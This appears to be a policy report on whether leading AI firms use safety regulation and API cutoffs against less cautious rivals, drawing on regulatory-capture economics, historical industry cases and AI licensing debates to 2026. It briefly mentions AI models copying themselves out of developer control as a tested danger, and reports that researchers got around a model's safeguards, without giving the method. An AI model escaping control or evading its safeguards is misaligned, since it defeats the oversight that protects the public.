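# Regulation and API access cutoffs as incumbent tools against risk-tolerant rivals in AI

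## How a safety rule can also be a weapon against competitors

Leading AI companies have asked governments to regulate the industry, and several have also stopped competitors from using their models. They usually cite safety, security or contract terms. Critics answer that the aim, or at least the effect, is to raise competitors' costs. In October 2025 the White House's AI czar, David Sacks, accused Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. A week later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025) that making AI a force for progress includes "speaking honestly about risks and benefits".

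In Sacks's account, a company frightens the government into passing strict rules that it alone can easily meet, and those rules then drive out startups and open-source developers. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) summarised this account when he repeated it the following August. Economists have studied this mechanism for more than fifty years, and their work helps show when it would succeed and when it would hurt the company that tried it.

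In this report, an incumbent is a developer already at or near the front of the market, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A risk-tolerant rival is a competitor willing to build or release AI with fewer safeguards than the incumbents say they require. Training a model takes an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips. Developers call this computing power "compute" and count it in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Some laws set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. Others would require licensing, meaning official approval before a developer trains or releases a model. Such rules mostly concern frontier models, the most capable of their time.

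Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, called its parameters or weights. The developer can publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight and lets anyone download, run and modify it. Or it can keep them on its own servers and let outside software send requests through an API (application programming interface). The developer of an API model can end, narrow or weaken a customer's use at any time, which is called an access cutoff. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. API customers can also collect a model's answers in bulk and train another model on them. This is called distillation, and a weaker developer can use it to gain some of a stronger model's abilities.

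### Regulatory capture

The modern theory begins with *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), by the Chicago economist George Stigler. He argued that an industry typically acquires its own regulation, which then works "primarily for its benefit". The state can coerce, which no company can, and Stigler listed what an industry might want from that power: cash subsidies, control over the entry of new firms, measures against substitute products, and fixed prices. Cash is often less attractive than it looks, because new firms will enter the industry to share it. He therefore hypothesized that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry.

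Voters put up with this because each of them loses very little, while the few companies that benefit each gain a lot. Suppose a rule costs 100 million consumers $1 each and brings five companies $15 million each. The public loses more than the companies gain, but no consumer will give up an afternoon to save a dollar, and each company will gladly pay a lobbyist. The economist Mancur Olson argued that compact groups of producers organise more easily than scattered consumers do, and Stigler took the point from him, according to ProMarket (2021).

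Stigler's idea is now usually called "regulatory capture", though he never used the phrase in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. The phrase means regulation that comes to serve the regulated industry, or some firms in it, at the public's expense. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues require both an outcome against the public interest and industry influence that brought it about. This definition excludes lobbying that leads to a good law and bad laws that legislators wrote without industry's help.

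There is reason to expect regulatory capture in AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists fast technical change, regulators who know less than the companies they oversee, and concentrated resources as conditions that make capture more likely. Resources in AI are clearly concentrated. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a state-of-the-art model could already cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and large companies spread that cost over more customers than small ones can.

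Still, Stigler's "as a rule" is too strong, as another contributor to ProMarket complained, and he allowed for exceptions such as heavy taxes on whiskey. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, concedes that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep competitors out. Capture can also weaken rules or prevent them. When Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in 17 sessions in early 2024, a majority worried that industry would obtain weak rules or none, and most did not think that American AI policy was captured at the time. The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* reports 249 instances of capture patterns in 100 news articles, which suggests that industry influence is widespread but does little to show whether it makes any particular rule stricter or weaker. The experts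 interviewed by Wei and colleagues did not regard incumbents' requests for stricter rules as the main danger, so those requests need a separate explanation.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle, an economist who reviewed federal regulations in the 1970s, expected to teach regulators about needless costs. He found instead that industry representatives did not always oppose the costly rules, and that some were afraid he would get rid of them. His explanation, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), compared the pattern to the laws that closed American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, also supported them because the laws shut their legal competitors one day a week.

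The Baptists give politicians a public reason to act, and the bootleggers have money at stake. Yandle added that regulators liked such laws because they were easy to administer. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, has applied the comparison to AI, casting safety advocates as the Baptists.

The comparison to bootleggers and Baptists is less damning than people who use it tend to assume. Bootleggers can profit from a Sunday closing law even if the Baptists are right about alcohol, and the Baptists' sincerity isn't evidence about the bootleggers. Such a coalition can produce a good law or a bad one, and judging the law requires looking at how much harm drinking does and whether Sunday closing reduces it.

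### The arithmetic of raising rivals' costs

A costly rule may not help a large company, which has to obey it too. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when it does. In their model, one dominant firm sets the price and a fringe of small competitors follows. An event such as a regulation, a boycott or a supply squeeze raises the fringe's costs and perhaps the leader's as well. The fringe firms produce less and the price goes up. The leader profits if the price it can charge rises by more than its own average cost does.

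Take a testing rule that adds $3 to rivals' cost on every unit they sell and $1 to the leader's. Assume that buyers take 1,000 fewer units for each dollar added to the price, and that rivals supply 2,000 fewer for each dollar they lose on a unit. If the leader holds its own output steady, the price settles $2 higher:

- Buyers, paying $2 more, take 2,000 fewer units.
- Rivals, with $3 more in costs and $2 more in price, lose $1 a unit and supply 2,000 fewer.
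- The leader sells as many as before, collects $2 more on each, spends $1 more, and gains $1 a unit.

If the rule also costs the leader $3 a unit, the price still rises by $2, so the leader earns $1 less on each unit it sells. Whether the leader gains depends on whether the price rises by more than its own costs. It can therefore come out ahead despite a real burden, or lose from a rule that hurts its rivals just as much.

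If buyers can easily switch to something the rule doesn't cover, such as a free model from abroad, the price barely rises and the leader has spent its $1 for nothing. The model helps identify what to measure, but it fits AI only roughly, because several very large companies compete at the frontier and some of them care more about market share than about this year's prices.

Salop and Scheffman thought raising rivals' costs was a more credible strategy than predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until its competitors give up. It requires no such loss, and it is profitable even if nobody leaves the market, because higher costs make rivals weaker competitors. They observed that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals while being "virtually costless" to the firm behind it. Buyers pay more, and if the standard does not improve the product, buyers and sellers together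 are worse off. But this calculation omits benefits to anyone else, such as bystanders who would have died in an accident that the rule prevents. Sponsors of AI safety rules usually have these benefits in mind.

The same reasoning applies to access cutoffs. A company that builds a coding assistant on someone else's model buys that model as an input. If the supplier also sells a coding assistant and ends the company's access, the company must switch to a model that is more expensive or less suited to its product. The supplier loses the fees it was earning from the company. Salop and Scheffman described this tradeoff in their discussion of vertical price squeezes, where a firm sacrifices profit on the input to earn more on the finished product. A supplier can cut off a single competitor without legislation.

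### Fixed costs and exemptions for small firms

Many of the duties that legislators propose for AI developers impose costs that do not grow with sales. A company writes one safety plan and hires one set of auditors whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. In *Raising rivals fixed costs*, Hviid and Olczak point out that the traditional theory dealt with variable costs, which rise with output. Higher fixed costs may leave unit prices unchanged for a while and do harm instead by leading small firms to close or never start.

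If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.2% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue but 40% for one with $50 million, a share few businesses could survive. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's argument that rules can favour large firms even when they improve health or safety on balance. He gave drug approval and bank regulation as examples.

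Legislators can reverse this effect by exempting small firms. If the duties begin at $500 million in revenue, the small company pays nothing and the large one still pays its $20 million, so the rule slightly disadvantages the incumbent. Legislators may favor small firms anyway. Stigler observed that small firms have more influence with legislators than in the market, and that the smallest oil refiners had received the largest import quotas relative to their size. A bill's backers also know that an exemption makes it look less anticompetitive. "We don't want to stifle competition or even just be accused of stifling competition," Amodei said of one California bill, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*.

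An exemption does nothing for a large risk-tolerant rival. A competitor with $10 billion in revenue is above the exemption threshold, as the incumbent is, and the $20 million is a small sum to it. Its main burden is changing its current practices to meet the rule. When Anthropic endorsed the same bill, it noted that the requirements would formalise practices that it and other frontier companies already followed. The new duty adds little burden for those companies. A large rival without those practices has to build them, and if the rule can delay a release, it may also lose months of sales. The charges that a rule crushes startups and that it handicaps a reckless giant therefore need separate answers.

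### Why a safety rule has to bind the careless

People who support such rules out of concern for safety have their own reason to want them to bind that rival. A single careless developer might be able to cause the harm they fear, perhaps by releasing a model that helps someone make a pathogen or by losing control of a system it has trained. If so, everyone is exposed to the least careful developer capable of causing that harm, however careful the others are.

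If five hypothetical developers each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is a little under 10%. If four of them adopt safeguards that cut their own risk to 0.1% each, the combined risk falls to about 2.4%, and nothing more the four can do will bring it below 2%. If the fifth adopts the safeguards too, the combined risk falls to 0.5%.

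Voluntary restraint could do worse than this in practice. Safeguards take time and money, so the fifth developer can sell sooner and at a lower price, and it may win customers, investors and staff from the careful four. Those four can foresee this, so they hesitate to go first. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes American labs and policymakers who fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead. The strongest form of the conclusion is that restraint fails at its main task if it leaves the careless developer free. An effective rule must bind that developer, which necessarily burdens it more than the others because it has the most to change.

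The argument applies only to developers whose models could do the damage, so it does not justify burdening every developer regardless of capability. A small company years behind the frontier probably has no such model. The argument is also weaker if the least careful developer is abroad, because a national law may then burden domestic competitors without reducing the greatest danger.

The fact that a safety rule falls hardest on an incumbent's less cautious competitors does not show why the incumbent supported it. Critics often take that burden as a sign that the incumbent wanted to hobble its rivals, but an incumbent that was simply afraid of what a risk-tolerant rival might release would also back a rule that burdened that rival. Distinguishing the two motives requires evidence that only one of them would predict.

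### Five tests

Five questions help uncover such evidence about a law or a cutoff. None is decisive, and a measure can do well on one and badly on another.

*Who pays* is the question of how much the measure adds to the sponsor's costs, to each kind of competitor's costs, and to the prices customers face. A duty the sponsor already fulfils adds almost nothing to its costs. Both readings predict a burden on risk-tolerant rivals, so a burden on competitors who pose little danger is better evidence that the rule is a weapon. A rule that drives careful startups out of business is hard to defend with the weakest-link argument.

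The test of *fit to the hazard* is whether the measure matches the danger its sponsor describes, or whether a less exclusionary one would work. Stigler applied this reasoning to US limits on oil imports, which the government imposed in the name of national defence and which by his estimate cost consumers $5 billion or more a year. He argued that if defence had been the goal, a tariff would have served it more economically, and the treasury would have collected the gains that the quotas gave to oil companies. He also cited Texas and Louisiana, which in the early 1930s allowed a truck twice the payload if it served only one railway station and so did not compete with the trains, although the number of stations it served made no difference to how it wore the road. For an AI measure, the corresponding question might be whether a supplier that fears one dangerous use has blocked that use or a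 whole company.

The *self-application* test is whether a rule would bind its sponsor. An incumbent that wants outside testing for all frontier models, including its own, is more credible than one whose proposal spares its own products. But a company can easily pass this test by binding itself to what it was already doing. Giving up something it had planned to do would be stronger evidence.

The test of *consistency over time* is whether the sponsor held its view when doing so was against its interests, for instance before it had a lead to protect or when a large customer objected. A company invites suspicion if it identifies a danger in the same month that a competitor appears. But people also change their minds for good reasons, and in a field that moves this fast the danger may be new. A long record is also weaker evidence than it seems if the company has built its brand on the view, because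 the view may by then be earning it money.

*Openness* means that the sponsor discloses the measure and outsiders can check the reasons for it. Statutes are fairly open because legislators have to publish them, although the lobbying behind them may stay hidden. Cutoffs are harder to check because a supplier may give its reasons only to the customer it has cut off. If the supplier quietly weakens a model instead, even the customer may not find out.

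### Motive and effect

These tests cover both what a measure did and why its sponsor wanted it, which are separate questions. Effects can be measured without knowing anyone's intentions. In *Anticompetitive Exclusion*, Krattenmaker and Salop (1986) proposed judging claims of exclusion by whether the conduct raised rivals' costs enough, relative to the firm's own, for the firm to raise its price. A company can do that while sincerely wanting safety, and a rule backed for cynical reasons can still make the public safer, or hurt its sponsor if the sponsor misjudged the costs.

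Motives are harder to establish, partly because there may be several at once. Researchers worried about pathogens and managers worried about market share may favour the same bill, and in AI one person can have both concerns. In its published constitution for Claude, which Lansing (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, Anthropic argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to less careful developers. Anyone who believes this will count a sale that Anthropic wins from a reckless competitor as a small gain for safety. Self-interest and principle then nearly always favour the same action, so observers cannot tell from the action which one motivated it. Fortune (2026) took a similar view of an essay that Amodei had published that January. It remarked that his remedies suited his company's position in the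 market, but did not call him insincere.

Those who accuse incumbents of regulatory capture have interests too. Wei and colleagues question whether some of these accusations are sincere, and cite the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as one example. A company that sells or invests in lightly safeguarded models gains from a weak rule, much as an incumbent may gain from a strict one. But critics' positions do not always match their financial interests. Joe Lonsdale, who warned in September 2026 that the rules Anthropic and OpenAI favour could create an oligopoly, is an investor in Anthropic, as Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026) reported.

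## What happened when leading firms in other industries backed regulation

Economists have tested the theory of raising rivals' costs on older industries, where the rules took effect long enough ago for their results to be visible. Each case raises three questions that must be answered separately: whether the firms that stood to benefit did gain, whether their rivals lost, and whether the hazard shrank.

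### Child labour in English mills

The UK Parliament's *1833 Factories Act* restricted child labour in textile mills and, with some exceptions, barred anyone under 18 from working there between 8:30 in the evening and 5:30 in the morning. People generally credited the law to humanitarian feeling, but Marvel (1977) argued in *Factory Regulation* that the owners of large steam-powered mills also stood to gain from it.

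Jane Takes On History's *Bootleggers, Baptists, and Child Labor* (2020) summarises Marvel's reasoning. The smaller mills ran on river water and stopped during droughts and floods, so their owners wanted children to work long hours to make up the lost time. Steam mills depended less on children, so limits on child labour cost them less. Electoral reform in 1832 had brought many businessmen into Parliament, including some large textile manufacturers. Marvel concluded that the Act passed "because of the new political power granted to the textile industry".

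The Act probably did burden water mills more than steam mills. No reliable national figures exist, but data from particular districts and factories imply that children's share of the workforce was 50% to 200% higher in water mills. This does not show how much the steam mills gained, and their owners' motives are harder to establish. According to UK Parliament, manufacturers in Lancashire and Yorkshire helped champion the campaign for better conditions. They could have pitied the children, wanted to hurt the water mills, or both. Özgür (2012) notes in *Senior vs. Polanyi on the Motivations Behind the 1833 Factory Act* that people have questioned the politicians' motives ever since.

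Children seem to have gained less from the early Factory Acts than campaigners hoped. *Child labour and industrialization* (You, 2025) linked factory records to the 1851 census and concluded that the Acts did not reduce children's factory employment quickly or effectively. They may still have shortened the hours of the children who kept working in factories.

### Cotton dust and share prices

There is better data, and sharper disagreement, about an American rule on cotton dust, which can cause a disabling lung disease called byssinosis, or brown lung. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, limited workers' exposure to the dust. The textile industry's trade association challenged the rule in court and lost (Environmental Law Reporter, *Supreme Court Upholds OSHA's Cotton Dust Standard, Deals Setback to Cost-Benefit Analysis*). Yet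 Maloney and McCormick (1982), in *A Positive Theory of Environmental Quality Regulation*, argued that some mills could profit from the rule. If a mill could comply cheaply, the price of its cloth might rise by more than its costs.

They looked for this profit with an event study, which measures how far a company's shares depart from their usual movement with the market. Suppose a mill's shares usually rise and fall by the same percentage as the market. If the market rises 1% on the day of a court ruling and the mill's shares rise 4%, the researcher attributes the other 3%, called the "abnormal return", to the ruling. For a company worth $500 million, that return is $15 million.

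Maloney and McCormick found positive abnormal returns for fourteen textile companies, using monthly returns over twelve months, according to Feroz, Haag and Raab (1995) in *Economic Consequences of OSHA Cotton Dust Regulation*. Investors apparently expected OSHA's cotton dust rule to make these companies richer. Hughes, Magat and Ricks (1986) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Economic Consequences of the OSHA Cotton Dust Standards*, using daily returns and seventeen events in the rule's history. No single event moved the shares by a significant amount, but together the events suggested that investors expected the industry to lose or roughly break even. The best estimate was that cotton companies lost roughly 23% of their market value, with no advantage for the larger ones.

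The method can produce such disagreements. News moves share prices only if it surprises investors, and a rule that officials have debated for years is unlikely to surprise them much. Over a twelve-month window, other news can move the shares as much as the rule does. The data also leave out small mills whose shares aren't traded, which are the firms that should lose under the theory. And a rise in a company's shares isn't evidence that its managers wanted the rule, since the textile industry was in court trying to overturn this one.

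Share prices also reflect forecasts, and in this case the forecasts were poor. OSHA had predicted capital costs of $550 million, but its 2000 review of the rule, *Occupational Exposure to Cotton Dust*, put the actual figure at $153 million in the same 1977 dollars. Mills had complied largely by buying modern machinery, which also made them more productive. Investors who relied on forecasts like OSHA's would have marked the shares down too much.

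Whether small mills suffered depends on which firms one counts. Feroz and colleagues, using company accounts, found that smaller firms bore a disproportionate share of the cost. OSHA found no significant harm to small businesses, and reported that the number of establishments with fewer than 20 employees grew by 21% between 1977 and 1992. Both could be right, because the company accounts came from a database of mostly listed firms, whose "small" companies are much bigger than OSHA's smallest. OSHA's growth figure also doesn't show how many small establishments there would have been without the rule.

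Byssinosis nearly disappeared among cotton textile workers after the 1978 rule. OSHA estimates that 12% had the disease just before the rule and about 0.7% by the time of the review. The number of sick workers fell from about 12,000 to 700. *Cotton dust regulation* accepts that the rule improved workers' health for much less than expected, but argues that it still cost far more than the improvement was worth and that cheaper methods could have achieved similar results.

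### Philip Morris asks for a regulator

A company's internal papers sometimes show why it supports a rule, which share prices cannot do. Philip Morris USA, the country's leading cigarette maker, had fought the authority of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to the Supreme Court, but in February 2000 it began seeking regulation by the agency. According to *Thank You for Regulating*, some public-health advocates at the time thought the company had changed its mind for legitimate reasons, while cynics thought it was acting out of self-interest. Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in June 2009.

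Lawsuits had by then made many of the industry's secret documents public. Patricia McDaniel and her co-author Malone used them to study Philip Morris's switch to supporting regulation, and UCSF's *Study Shows Philip Morris Pursued Tobacco Regulation to Enhance Its Image* (2005) summarises their findings. Support for regulation was part of a broad effort to recast the company as socially responsible. Its bad reputation had been hurting its share price, political influence and employee morale. Philip Morris worked closely with legislators and ran polls that contrasted two extremes to make the public appear to support its position.

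This motive was selfish, but it differed from the motive in the theory of raising rivals' costs, because a better reputation would have helped Philip Morris even if the law had cost its competitors nothing. An observer who knew only that the market leader wanted regulation might well have misjudged its motive.

The documents predate the law, so they show what the company hoped to gain but are much less useful for judging the results. Some public-health researchers worried that cigarette makers would use the words "FDA regulated" to rehabilitate their products' image. Americans had been giving up smoking for decades before 2009, so the law's effect is hard to isolate.

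### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont's case is the best evidence that a rule can benefit a company that backs it and still protect the public. DuPont was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont resisted restrictions for more than a decade. In September 1986, a little over a year after British scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole, it endorsed international limits, and a year later it supported the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that imposed them.

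Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) explain in *There's Money in the Air* how DuPont could gain from a treaty restricting CFCs. CFCs had become a poor business because Americans had stopped using them in spray cans, producers had too much capacity, and prices had not risen in real terms for over ten years. DuPont had identified possible substitutes by the late 1970s but expected them to sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs, and no customer would pay that while the old chemicals were available. A treaty would create a market for the substitutes. Few companies had the skill and capital to make them, so competition would be weaker and margins higher.

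Small producers, especially in developing countries, could not compete in the new markets and were the main losers. The other large chemical companies gained along with DuPont, including European ones that had at first been suspicious of its change of position. Maxwell and Briscoe give no figures for DuPont's eventual profits. Congress reduced those profits by taxing the windfall from scarce CFCs and limiting some of the substitutes. Electronics companies, which had been among DuPont's most profitable customers, reduced them further by finding ways to clean circuit boards with water or to avoid cleaning them at all.

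DuPont's switch would look more calculated if it already had finished CFC substitutes to sell when the treaty was signed. Dugoua (2021), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, compared CFC substitutes with molecules that had similar uses but no connection to ozone, and found that patents on the substitutes increased substantially after countries signed the treaty. According to a summary of the research, the treaty regime triggered almost all of the science and innovation on substitutes. This contradicts the popular story that the alternatives were ready beforehand, but not Maxwell and Briscoe's account, in which DuPont had only candidates that it had stopped developing. DuPont could still have expected to gain from the treaty without finished products, since it estimated in 1986 that alternatives could reach the market in volume in roughly five years, given the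 right incentives (DuPont, 1986).

DuPont always maintained that it had followed the science. Its own scientists concluded in 1986 that continued growth in CFC production would deplete the ozone layer. In March 1988, less than a week after an expert panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. One official told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the company had already made the important decision in 1986, with the commercial implications in mind.

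DuPont wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years when the Environmental Protection Agency wanted ten. By 1991, with its substitutes coming to market, DuPont was urging the agency to move faster. It also opposed tight limits on HCFCs, which damage ozone less than CFCs, while planning to meet up to 40% of future CFC demand with them. DuPont had safety arguments for each position, but the positions followed its product plans closely enough to suggest that commercial interest at least influenced the pace.

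The treaty still worked. Demand for the two main CFCs fell faster than DuPont had expected, and Dugoua describes the phase-out as one of the rare successes of global environmental cooperation. Environmentalists complained that the treaty did not go far enough. *Du Pont*, a Greenpeace report, objected that it protected the industry's profits by letting developing countries use CFCs until 2010 and HCFCs until 2040.

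### Data protection and Google's market share

A rule can favour large companies whether or not they asked for it. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), enforceable from 25 May 2018, limits how companies collect and share personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of global revenue. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) measures the law's effects on the vendors that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics and similar services, but does not examine who lobbied for it.

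Researchers scanned more than 27,000 popular websites just before the GDPR compliance deadline and repeatedly until the end of the year, appearing each time as a visitor from France. Within a week of the deadline, the average site had cut its vendors by about 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4. Sites tended to keep the biggest vendors. Among sites that used both Google's advertising platform and a competing service and dropped one, 98.9% kept Google's.

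Johnson and colleagues measured concentration by adding up the squares of the vendors' market shares, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly and close to zero for a market of many tiny firms. The total rose by 17%, from 146 to 171, and by 25% in advertising, though both increases were from a low base. Without Google and Facebook, the total would have fallen slightly. But visitor measurement was already highly concentrated, at 4,116, and its score rose by 239 points, more than twice the increase at which American regulators began to scrutinise a merger.

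A vendor's market share can grow even as its business shrinks, as when it loses 5% of its client sites while the whole market shrinks by 15%. The researchers also could not observe prices. By the end of 2018, the number of vendors and overall concentration had both returned to about their starting levels, although advertising remained about 6% more concentrated. Enforcement was weak, and regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020. Many sites kept loading tracking files before visitors had consented, so the early gain in privacy may have been small.

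The study's main weakness is the lack of a control group. The law affected European sites and many foreign ones, so there was no clean comparison, and the researchers had only one scan from before the deadline. They trust the sudden drop more than the later recovery, because websites had been adding vendors for years and would probably have continued without the law. They report that Peukert and colleagues (2022) also found higher concentration and a dominant role for Google, using data on how websites treated American visitors. That study supports the result, but it also compares the same market before and after the deadline.

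Johnson and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which advertising restrictions made the cigarette and alcohol markets more concentrated. A newcomer needs advertising more than a well-known brand does. This is some reason to think that a market leader like Philip Morris could gain from marketing limits, even though its documents emphasise its image.

### What to expect in a new industry

A costly rule will probably burden small firms more than large ones, whoever asked for it. The broadest support comes from a study of wages and profits across American manufacturing industries from 1974 to 1978. *Predation through Regulation* (Bartel and Thomas, 1985) concluded that workplace-safety and pollution rules benefited large unionised firms in the North and Midwest at the expense of small non-union firms in the South and West. This was partly because OSHA policed small and non-union firms more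 intensively per worker, so a rule can favour large firms even if its text treats all firms alike. Bartel and Thomas had to use fines as a stand-in for the cost of complying with OSHA's rules. They also did not test whether the rules were worth having, and acknowledged that their argument that the rules were predatory was "incomplete" for that reason.

When a leading firm supports a rule, it is reasonable to suspect that the firm expects to benefit, but harder to guess how. DuPont wanted a market for new products and Philip Morris wanted a better reputation, and neither plan depended on compliance costs hurting competitors. The firm may also be wrong, as DuPont was about the electronics industry. Its support is a poor guide to whether the rule will work. Byssinosis fell steeply under a rule that the textile industry fought, as did CFC use under a rule that the largest CFC producer endorsed.

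These cases cannot show how often incumbents use regulation against rivals. Researchers chose most of them because they looked suspicious, such as when a company asked for limits on its own product. If a large firm backs a sensible rule and competition barely changes, few economists will write a paper about it. Bartel and Thomas avoid some of this bias by covering manufacturing as a whole, but they measured who gained, not who had asked for the rules.

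The older hazards were also easier to measure. OSHA could count workers with damaged lungs, and atmospheric scientists could measure ozone. Many AI rules are meant to prevent disasters that have never happened, and if none occurs, it will be hard to tell whether the rules prevented one or there was never any danger.

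## Licensing and pre-release approval, from Altman's 2023 testimony to the bills of 2026

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a US Senate subcommittee to regulate his industry. ChatGPT was less than six months old, and OpenAI had the strongest model on the market. Altman proposed a new federal agency that would license any AI project above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. The agency would set safety standards, such as tests of whether a model could copy itself out of its developer's control, and independent experts would audit companies to check that they complied.

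Altman also told the senators that he did not want to slow down small companies or open-source developers. Later that month, he and two colleagues wrote on OpenAI's website that less capable models should not need licences or audits. But he never said exactly where the threshold should be, so nobody could tell which of OpenAI's competitors would need a licence. Large companies also disagreed about licensing. IBM's witness at the Senate hearing opposed a new agency and preferred rules for particular uses of AI.

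Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made a fuller case that July in *Frontier AI Regulation*, whose authors included academics and employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They argued for checking frontier models before release because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is out, and its abilities spread as others copy or steal it. They wanted governments to set standards, make developers register and report, and enforce compliance, possibly through licences. They also acknowledged the danger of regulatory capture.

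### The accusations of 2023

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had already applied Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). His bootleggers were chief executives who stood to profit from a government-protected cartel. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of attempting regulatory capture. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, said some large companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they did not want to compete with open source.

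Andreessen's firm invested in AI startups and Meta was giving away open-weight models, so both men had commercial reasons to oppose licensing. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, replied to Ng that he had left Google to speak freely about the danger. His example shows that the fear was not just a corporate invention, though companies may still have been using it.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor opposed licensing for reasons that did not depend on anyone's motives. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), they argued that the cost of training a model of any given ability keeps falling, so an agency would have to police more and more developers, eventually all over the world. They also argued that a few licensed companies would supply everybody, and a flaw in one model would spread to all the products built on it.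 They preferred to strengthen the defences of likely targets.

Falling costs are a good argument against trying to suppress a capability permanently, but a licence that delays it by a year could still help if defenders use the year well. Anthropic voluntarily did something similar in April 2026, when it judged Claude Mythos Preview too good at finding software flaws for general release and gave it only to selected organisations. Whether a legal delay would justify the loss of competition depends on how fast other developers catch up and how much defenders can repair before then.

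### OpenAI changes its position

OpenAI was less keen on regulation that was about to bind it. In June 2023 Time magazine reported that the company had lobbied the European Union to loosen its AI Act. OpenAI had told officials in 2022 that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 was not in itself "high-risk", a label that carried heavy legal duties. Altman could reply that he wanted governments to license far more powerful future models, whereas the EU was considering duties for products already on sale. OpenAI still looks bad on the self-application test, because it resisted a law under consideration while Altman supported a hypothetical rule.

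In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. By then OpenAI had more competitors close behind it, including xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek. If he had wanted licensing to keep rivals out, he had more reason to support it in 2025 than in 2023. He may have concluded that a licence would slow OpenAI more than its rivals. The White House had also become hostile to regulation, which made asking for it politically riskier. Either explanation suggests that his support in 2023 was conditional, and neither fits a long-term plan to exclude rivals.

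### Anthropic's regulator modelled on aviation

Anthropic was the next large developer to ask for a regulator with the power to stop releases. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed modelling AI regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified outsiders would test powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse a release. The testers could work for a public agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

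Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the framework the company released with the essay, would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue. A startup below both financial limits would be exempt, while Anthropic would be among the first companies subject to fines.

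The exemption weakens the charge that Anthropic wanted to crush startups, but also leaves a safety gap. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about falling costs, a small company will eventually be able to build a model as dangerous as Mythos Preview, and the framework would not cover it.

Anthropic had previously asked only for transparency. Amodei said that rules written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have missed the real risks, and that Mythos Preview had since made the danger undeniable. The timing is less suspicious than it might be because the evidence came from Anthropic's own product, and a rule based on it would have delayed Anthropic first. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* nevertheless argued that more regulation would probably entrench the company and undermine its competitors.

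### The government restricts the leaders first

The Trump administration preferred a voluntary system. On 2 June 2026 the president signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that told agencies to design one with AI developers. A developer could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using classified tests of their hacking ability. The order stated that this part of it did not authorise mandatory licensing.

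Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department went much further and used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June, with similar abilities to Mythos 5 but with safeguards against dangerous requests. Anthropic said it could comply with the ban only by shutting off both models for everyone, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

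The department apparently acted after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and would work equally well on other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government had not restricted. But Anthropic had judged Mythos 5 too dangerous to release widely without safeguards. The Center for AI Safety pointed out that one might well expect a government to step in if users could easily get past those safeguards.

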